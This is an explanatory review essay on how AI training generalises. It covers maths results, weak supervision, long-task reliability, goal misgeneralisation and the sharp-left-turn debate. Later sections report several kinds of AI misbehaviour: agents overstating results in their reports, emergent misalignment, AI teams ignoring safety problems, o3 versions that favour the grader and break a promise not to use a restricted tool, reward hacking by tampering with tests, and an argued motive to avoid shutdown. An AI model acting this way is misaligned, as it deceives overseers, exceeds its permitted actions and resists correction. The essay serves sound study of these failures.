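New proofs can rely heavily on old methods. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two completely different problems, and calls the solutions deeply creative. The training data contained many of the parts of these proofs but not the combination that solved each problem, so the proofs resemble the compositional generalisation seen in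 CLIP and small language models, on a much larger scale.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and search

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much each stage of training contributed. OpenAI says the model behind the unit distance result was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no training specifically for mathematics and no added software to guide a search for proofs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says a single agent produced almost all of the 372 October results, each from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The zeta function result did not follow the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

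Most of these results therefore did not require large external searches, but the model does a good deal of searching within its own reasoning. In the unit distance case, Shankar describes it moving quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then working methodically once it reached the crucial one. Bloom and Tsimerman both think AI has an advantage because it can follow unpromising or complicated approaches for longer than a person would.

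The model probably learned about Golod and Shafarevich's number fields during pretraining, and would otherwise have had to reinvent them. Reinforcement learning probably taught it to use such knowledge in long arguments and to abandon approaches that fail. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with small models suggest that the two kinds of training depend on each other, because reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve only when the pretrained model could already solve slightly harder problems some of the time. Researchers could measure pretraining's contribution directly by removing algebraic number theory from the training text, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and then posing the unit distance problem again.

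Proof checking separates correct answers from incorrect ones. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them, or 9%, and full solutions to about 6%. If a model also produced convincing but wrong proofs for many of the others, a reader who couldn't check them would learn little from the correct ones. Wood warns that it will often be easier for models to convince people that they have a proof than to produce a correct one.

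Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, and another 14 had needed repairs. The company warned that some results without formal proofs "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Even with a formal proof, a person must confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. This is easy for the zeta function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

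A proof checker can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. It doesn't need a known solution, so training can continue on problems that nobody has solved.

### Rediscovering a training method

Models have done much worse at inventing new machine-learning methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models try to find a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. The human-designed method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

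The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, the models' methods would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent such a method themselves.

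By contrast, Fortune names Claude Fable 5 as the model behind the Jacobian counterexample in mathematics. Whether a training method raises a score can also be checked, but each measurement requires a training run, and the result may depend partly on chance. A model can try hundreds of steps of a mathematical argument in the time that one such experiment takes.

The comparison also favours mathematics in some ways. Epoch's test used a single human method that its inventors had already shown to work, and other researchers given the same time might not have found it either. The mathematical successes are the best results from thousands of attempts on many problems. The test therefore shows that these models could not reliably match one particular good idea, but it does not show that they cannot invent methods.

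The models' written reports overstated their results. Epoch noticed because it could run the methods and compare their scores, but much research has no single score to compare. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks with easily verified results, and that success on them is little evidence that models can do open-ended work.

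### Supervision by a weaker model

People cannot quickly check the answers to many difficult questions. A model might recommend an economic policy whose effects take twenty years to appear, or write a program too large for anyone to review fully. In training, people would have to judge such answers without reliably knowing whether they were right. A model trained on those judgments might learn to give either the best answer it can or the answer its supervisors would mistakenly approve.

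Nobody can yet test this directly, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a substitute in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, with some mistakes. Next they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives an estimate of the best it can do, called the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

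PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the large model trained on the small model's labels recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 would mean that it did no better than the small one, and 1 would mean that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

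The large models usually outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks where a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, adding a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, where ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap.

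Pretraining explains much of the success. GPT-4 already had the knowledge needed for the language tasks, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. This works best if the supervisor's mistakes have no simple pattern. If a fifth of the labels on film reviews are wrong at random, a large model will still learn to recognise positive reviews. But if the supervisor marks every sarcastic review as positive, the large model can learn to do the same.

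Burns and colleagues acknowledge two important differences between their experiment and the situation they want to study. First, human mistakes may be easier for a future model to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4, because the future model will have been trained on so much human writing. Second, GPT-4's pretraining data contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well, and people are much better supervisors than GPT-2. Pretraining data would contain no such examples of a skill that no human has. This is the coverage explanation again, so the experiment probably overstates how well weak supervision would work on problems beyond human ability.

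### Training on easy problems, testing on hard ones

Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalisation, avoids wrong labels by training only on problems that people can solve, in the hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained a model to score solutions to the easier problems in a competition mathematics dataset, then used it to choose among solutions to the harder ones. The scoring model remained useful on the harder problems, so people might be able to train a model to score solutions to problems they cannot solve themselves.

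A broader study found less transfer. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them, rather than by human opinions of difficulty. They then fine-tuned models on questions from one difficulty level and tested them on the others. Neither easy nor hard training questions consistently improved results across the whole range, and transfer was often weaker between levels that were further apart.

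The earlier reinforcement learning experiments suggest one reason the results vary. Training on easy problems can prepare a model for hard problems that require more of the same steps, but it helps much less with problems that require a new kind of step.

Researchers knew the correct answers in all of these experiments, so the "hard" problems were harder than the training examples but still within people's abilities. Researchers also need those answers to calculate a PGR, because the strong ceiling comes from training on correct labels. For a question that nobody can answer or check, they would have no ceiling to compare with, and they could rate a model that had learned its supervisors' mistakes as highly as one that had not.

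## Do models stay reliable over long tasks carried out alone?

Models can complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025, but their reliability varies greatly with the kind of work. Small errors add up over a long task, and a model's own mistakes can lead it to make more. Training on whole tasks probably reduces both problems, mainly for work whose results are easy to check.

### How a task can create its own shift

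An agentic episode is a run in which a model takes many actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. To fix a bug, for example, a model might read a file, edit it, run the tests and read the error message. In most of the experiments described so far, apart from the interactive games, researchers chose the inputs in advance. In an episode, the model's actions determine what it sees next, and its earlier output stays in its context, the text it works from.

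Suppose the model deletes a line that another file needs. The next error message results from the model's own mistake, one that the programmers whose work it learned from may never have made. The task began with familiar inputs, but the model now faces inputs that were rare or absent in training, which is a covariate shift caused by its own actions.

Even without any shift, errors accumulate. If a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, then the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a model completes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9%, it completes 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

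H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If steps succeed independently and a task requires every step to succeed, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which might barely show on a test of single steps, therefore allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent. It overestimates the success rate if accuracy falls during the task, for example because the context gets longer or one small mistake leads to others. It underestimates the success rate if the model can correct its mistakes. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten in time has an effective accuracy of 99.9% per step, so it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. The calculation can also underestimate the success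 rate if errors are concentrated in a few tasks. A model that makes no mistakes in 98 of 100 tasks and gets half the steps wrong in the other two has an average accuracy of 99% per step but completes 98% of the tasks.

### Learning to recover

Researchers in robotics and control studied this problem long before language models. In imitation learning, a learner copies the actions of an expert, much as a language model in pretraining learns to continue text that people wrote. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how much worse the learner can do than the expert. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result, the difference in expected reward is at most about

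min{H, εH²}

Here H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point, and ε is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. The square comes from the worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake. A longer task gives it more chances to make a first mistake and more steps on which to lose points afterwards. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 10 points for a 100-step task and 40 points for a 200-step task. A learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose about 0.1 points on the shorter task and 0.2 on the longer one.

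An expert's examples cannot teach a learner to recover from mistakes the expert never makes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method called DAgger to correct this. The learner attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. The researchers add these examples to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) describes DAgger's theoretical guarantee as a substantial improvement on the quadratic one.

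The improvement depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Suppose that each mistake adds at most u to the total loss, and that ε now measures errors in the situations the learner itself reaches. The expected loss is then at most uεH, which grows in proportion to H, the length of the task. But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as H and the bound becomes εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if the learner can interact with the task during training.

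Like DAgger, reinforcement learning on whole episodes trains the model on the situations that its own actions create, including those that follow its mistakes. It does not need an expert to label each step, because the reward can depend only on the final result. However, the model may then receive only one reward for hundreds of actions.

### Adding numbers for 100 turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task when they already have the plan and all the knowledge they need. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had to give the new total without writing out its reasoning.

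All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would still have had an 86% chance, so accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, so length was not the only problem. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record was correct, so length alone was no longer much of a problem for them, but they still did worse when the record contained errors.

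One would expect self-conditioning from a model trained to predict text. A page of sums that starts with many mistakes probably has more further down, so a good prediction of the page includes them. More pretraining could therefore improve the model's predictions of such pages without improving its arithmetic.

Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them favor correct answers over likely continuations. Another possible explanation is that they did not refer to their earlier answers while reasoning, since removing the history from the context also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models. Ignoring earlier answers works when a model can recalculate the total from the original numbers, but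 it may not help with tasks like programming, where later work builds on earlier work. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including one that simulates online shopping.

They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these results would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per number for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length. Adding a list is unusually simple, though, and a model can split it into parts, which is not true of most long projects.

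### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model's earlier answers can also mislead it in short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 instructions from standard tests of programming, mathematics, writing and other tasks, and divided each into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must say how long it will take him to have 60. The answer is five hours. A model that has not yet been told about the melting might answer three hours, and has to abandon that answer when it is told.

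Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instruction at once. Performance in each model's best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but much less consistently.

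The table gives average scores on four of the tasks for two models.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, with all the pieces repeated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

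The most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. GPT-4o had the complete list when it gave its final answer in both cases, but it scored 14 points lower when the list followed a conversation, so missing information cannot explain the difference. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their earlier attempts.

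The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others. This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3, but the tasks differ. Each turn of the adding task was complete in itself, so a model could ignore its past answers, whereas in the conversations it had to combine facts from several turns. Longer answers in the conversations also gave the model more of its own assumptions to confuse with the user's requirements. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

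Much longer runs can fail in a similar way. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that went wrong after a mistake, such as misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and the models rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly related to when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

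### What a 50% time horizon means

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled professionals on each task, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and takes the point where it crosses 50% as the horizon.

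A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people 12 hours. This does not mean that it can work alone for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor can a user rely on it for 12-hour jobs. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate, it would have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take people just under four hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes.

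Whether a model fails depends heavily on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would have six identical results, instead of two-thirds. Many failures on long tasks therefore come from something the model consistently cannot do, not from random slips that build up. Longer tasks may be harder mainly because they are more likely to contain such an obstacle.

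Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

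Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

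The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

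### Research tasks at OpenAI

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

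Part of the difference between the two kinds of work may come from how much their steps depend on one another. Monitoring a training run can consist of many similar checks, where a mistake in one need not affect the next, whereas a change to the software that serves a model may have to work with many other parts at once. METR likewise would not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another.

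The rise from 23% to 46% was also not measured on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, and if so, the figures understate the progress.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Estimates based on METR's measure put the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time at 33 times the length Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data. The size of this gap is doubtful because the larger number is an extrapolation from other benchmarks. The two estimates may also measure task length differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take one of METR's professionals several days.

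The direction of the gap is easier to believe. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

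### Broader pretraining or practice on long tasks?

Better pretraining and training on long tasks have probably both contributed to longer time horizons. Time horizons grew exponentially from 2019, years before developers trained language models heavily on long tasks, so better pretraining must explain much of the early growth. Larger models also made fewer errors in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, even though it required hardly any knowledge.

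Growth then sped up as developers expanded reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term. Greenblatt had thought it possible that much more reinforcement learning would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but saw no such jump. These trends do not show how much each cause contributed, because developers changed the models' pretraining, later training and surrounding software at the same time.

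Comparing models that share the same pretraining is more informative. DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers in one turn when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version trained to reason, could add over 100. Some of this gain came from writing out the steps, which also helped models not trained to reason. The Qwen3 reasoning models were also stable, which is further evidence that later training can matter more than pretraining for this kind of reliability.

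If training on long tasks works by bringing them into the training distribution, it should help most with the kinds of task that developers include. The uneven results fit this. Agents have improved most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and provide a reward, and less in work such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Reasoning models also gained no advantage when instructions arrived in pieces, which training on complete problems would not have prepared them for. But developers keep most of their training tasks secret, and work that requires judgement may simply be harder.

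A direct test would train one pretrained model on several kinds of long task and hold back another kind, such as running a business. If the model stayed reliable on the held-back kind, it would have learned something general about checking its work and recovering from mistakes. Repeating the experiment on models with different amounts of pretraining would show how much that ability depends on pretraining.

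## Do trained aims and conduct carry over as well as skills?

Trained aims and conduct do not reliably carry over as well as skills. A model can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing something its developers did not intend, so high accuracy under shift does not show that it is safe. More varied training can correct this if it separates the intended aim from other aims that earn the same reward. Such training may fail when the other aim is to earn the reward itself.

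Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe distribution shift as a safety problem. They imagine a cleaning robot that has learned which products work well on factory floors. In an office, the same harsh products could do a lot of damage, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. They argue that a system used on a different distribution from its training data should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings can fail to do either, transcribing noisy recordings wrongly but with high confidence.

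The cleaning robot makes mistakes because it doesn't know what the products or the soap will do. But a robot could understand its surroundings well and still pursue the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

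Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in the new environment, but it earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different goal. An agent whose capabilities fail to generalise gets stuck or acts at random instead. To separate the two cases formally, the researchers compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, is p_agt(τ). Its probability if the agent has no goal and follows a fixed rule, averaged over possible rules, is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low and, on average,

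p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, the researchers calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. This calculation is impractical for large environments, so researchers usually have to infer a model's aims less formally from its behavior.

The aim an agent has learned can be hard to identify, because different parts of the agent can learn different things. The CoinRun agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned to value the end wall. It gave its highest estimates to positions next to the wall, whether or not a coin was there. But the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

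In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had made either choice wrong, because the target had been both yellow and a line.

In CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training did help, and placing it at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere. The original levels already had varied layouts and obstacles, but that variety only taught the agent to play well and did not teach it to look for the coin.

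The remedy is like removing a spurious correlation from fine-tuning data and has the same weakness, because someone has to notice which correlation to break. This becomes harder as training grows more complicated. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and identified salient features as one driver of their behaviour.

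### Do skills generalise further than aims?

The CoinRun agents learned everything from the game. A foundation model's training includes a vast amount of text about what people want, and researchers disagree about how much this helps its intended aims carry over to new situations. In this debate, "alignment" means how well a system's aims match those its developers intend, and "capabilities" means its skills.

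Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects some AI system eventually to master fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, and calls this transition a "sharp left turn". Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a logical structure, just as arithmetic applies to anything one counts. Training on many tasks therefore pushes a system towards general competence. But competence can serve almost any aim, and Soares sees no comparably strong push towards the intended one. Whatever its aim, a capable system would also have a reason to avoid being shut down, and this could override the restraint that developers had trained into it earlier.

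His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they helped people survive and reproduce. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires but did not make reproduction their goal, and they invented condoms.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit the first part of this argument, although developers also train models heavily on mathematics. The claim that nothing pushes strongly towards the intended aim is more doubtful for models whose training text is full of human aims. The argument also requires that a system pursue its goals coherently by the time it has great scientific skill, and a commenter on the post asks why the skill could not come first. The view is also hard to test, because Soares does not count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either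 way and concedes that most of the advance warning he expects has already appeared.

Millidge takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and children know what they want long before they can get it. The reward models developers use to score answers in training are often small additions to a language model. A system unsure about an outcome can also be cautious and assume it is bad, but acting effectively under uncertainty is much harder. Millidge also thinks models learn values mostly "for free" in pretraining, because people write about them constantly.

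That last claim is plausible as a claim about knowledge, since a model that can predict how people would judge an unfamiliar situation has learned something general about their values. But the same model can predict what a swindler would write next, so learning human values does not give it the aim of acting on them. Soares similarly notes that people who understand evolution still enjoy food for its own sake.

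Millidge's other reasons have weaknesses too. Playing safe works only if the system detects that it is unsure, which the overconfident speech recogniser did not. He also cites AI agents' struggles with long tasks as evidence that acting is harder than judging, but agents have improved greatly at such tasks since 2024. He acknowledges that a model trained to satisfy a less capable reward model may find and exploit the reward model's flaws, which is a version of the problem of supervision by weaker judges. He also says he does not fully understand how developers could instil values in an agent that has learned what those values are.

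#### The analogy with evolution

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human history should not count as evidence in this debate. Evolution changes the genome once per generation, while a brain that makes two updates a second, which Pope considers a conservative estimate, makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. In most animals, all of that learning is lost when the individual dies. Once humans could pass some of it on through culture, progress became much faster. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI training does not waste learning on a comparable scale, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump.

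Pope also rejects Soares's comparison of aims, which treats modern humans as ancestral humans in a new environment, like the CoinRun agent after the coin moved. Pope points out that a person born today has a new brain that learns from modern experience, which is more like training a fresh model on different data. The difference between ancestral and modern behaviour therefore does not show how a trained model will act after a shift.

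If Pope is right, Soares loses his main example but not his whole argument, since the lack of a strong push towards the intended aim would be a problem even without the evolution example. One reader of Pope's post also objects that it explains only the first human leap, because farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups even though all of them already had culture.

Pope expects alignment to generalise fairly well because existing methods keep working when developers change how they build models. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven technical advances, and expects none of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the methods. But a method can work on a new model design without making the model behave well in a new situation. Pope is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because this could gradually draw them away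 from human values.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a mostly pessimistic review of these arguments, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People can correct a closely supervised system when its conduct starts to go wrong, but Soares worries about one that has become too capable to correct.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Pope argues that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Experiments on language models suggest that "similar" can be surprisingly broad. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by giving malicious advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

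The effect depended on what the examples implied about the programmer. The wider misconduct did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code had the same flaws. One explanation is that pretraining had taught the models about many kinds of writer, and the unrequested flaws made it more likely that the writer was malicious. If so, broad pretraining allowed the training on insecure code to cause wider misconduct. Knowledge of human values would not have prevented this, because a model needs that knowledge to imitate someone who violates those values.

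Adding good examples may not solve the problem. *Selective Generalization* reports a consistent trade-off between improving a model's capabilities and preserving its alignment, and finds that mixing alignment data into the training set was not enough. It also notes that, according to Claude 4's documentation, training on AI safety data made the model less aligned.

These results show that trained conduct, not just skills, can generalise very widely. But developers do not fully control which lesson generalises.

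### Safe alone, less safe in a team

A model's conduct can also change with its surroundings, without further training. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied cooperative teams of AI agents that had each received alignment training individually. On software and consulting tasks, the teams acted less safely than single agents.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

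The agents probably had the skills they needed, because agents working alone checked more, and reorganising the team helped without retraining. This differs from CoinRun, where the agent had learned the wrong goal. A team member could have the right aim and still leave a problem alone because another agent might deal with it.

Human writing contains many examples of people doing that. Pretraining may therefore have taught the models this habit along with the values people profess, though the study does not establish where the habit came from.

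### Following the grader

In reinforcement learning, a program or another model, called the grader, usually scores each answer. The model being trained may learn to do what the developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two outcomes are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning models on invented articles and textbooks, because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt that stated the grader's preferences, or recognise it as a test.

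In one experiment, the documents concerned two ways of writing the same Python code, list comprehensions and for-loops. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership preferred loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so merely drawing attention to comprehensions would not create a gap.

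Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation. The models had not simply become more obedient to everyone, because when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little.

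*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also uses its method to study honesty. In this test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
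| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore made it only slightly more dishonest, while the opposite belief made it much more honest. This honesty is troubling because it could disappear if the model concluded that nobody was grading its honesty.

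To check their measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack (earn reward by cheating, for example by tampering with tests). The grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. The paper also cites earlier studies in which training on obvious reward hacking increased misconduct on unfamiliar prompts, as training on insecure code had done. Telling a model during such training that the cheating is acceptable can reduce this wider misconduct, but does not always prevent it.

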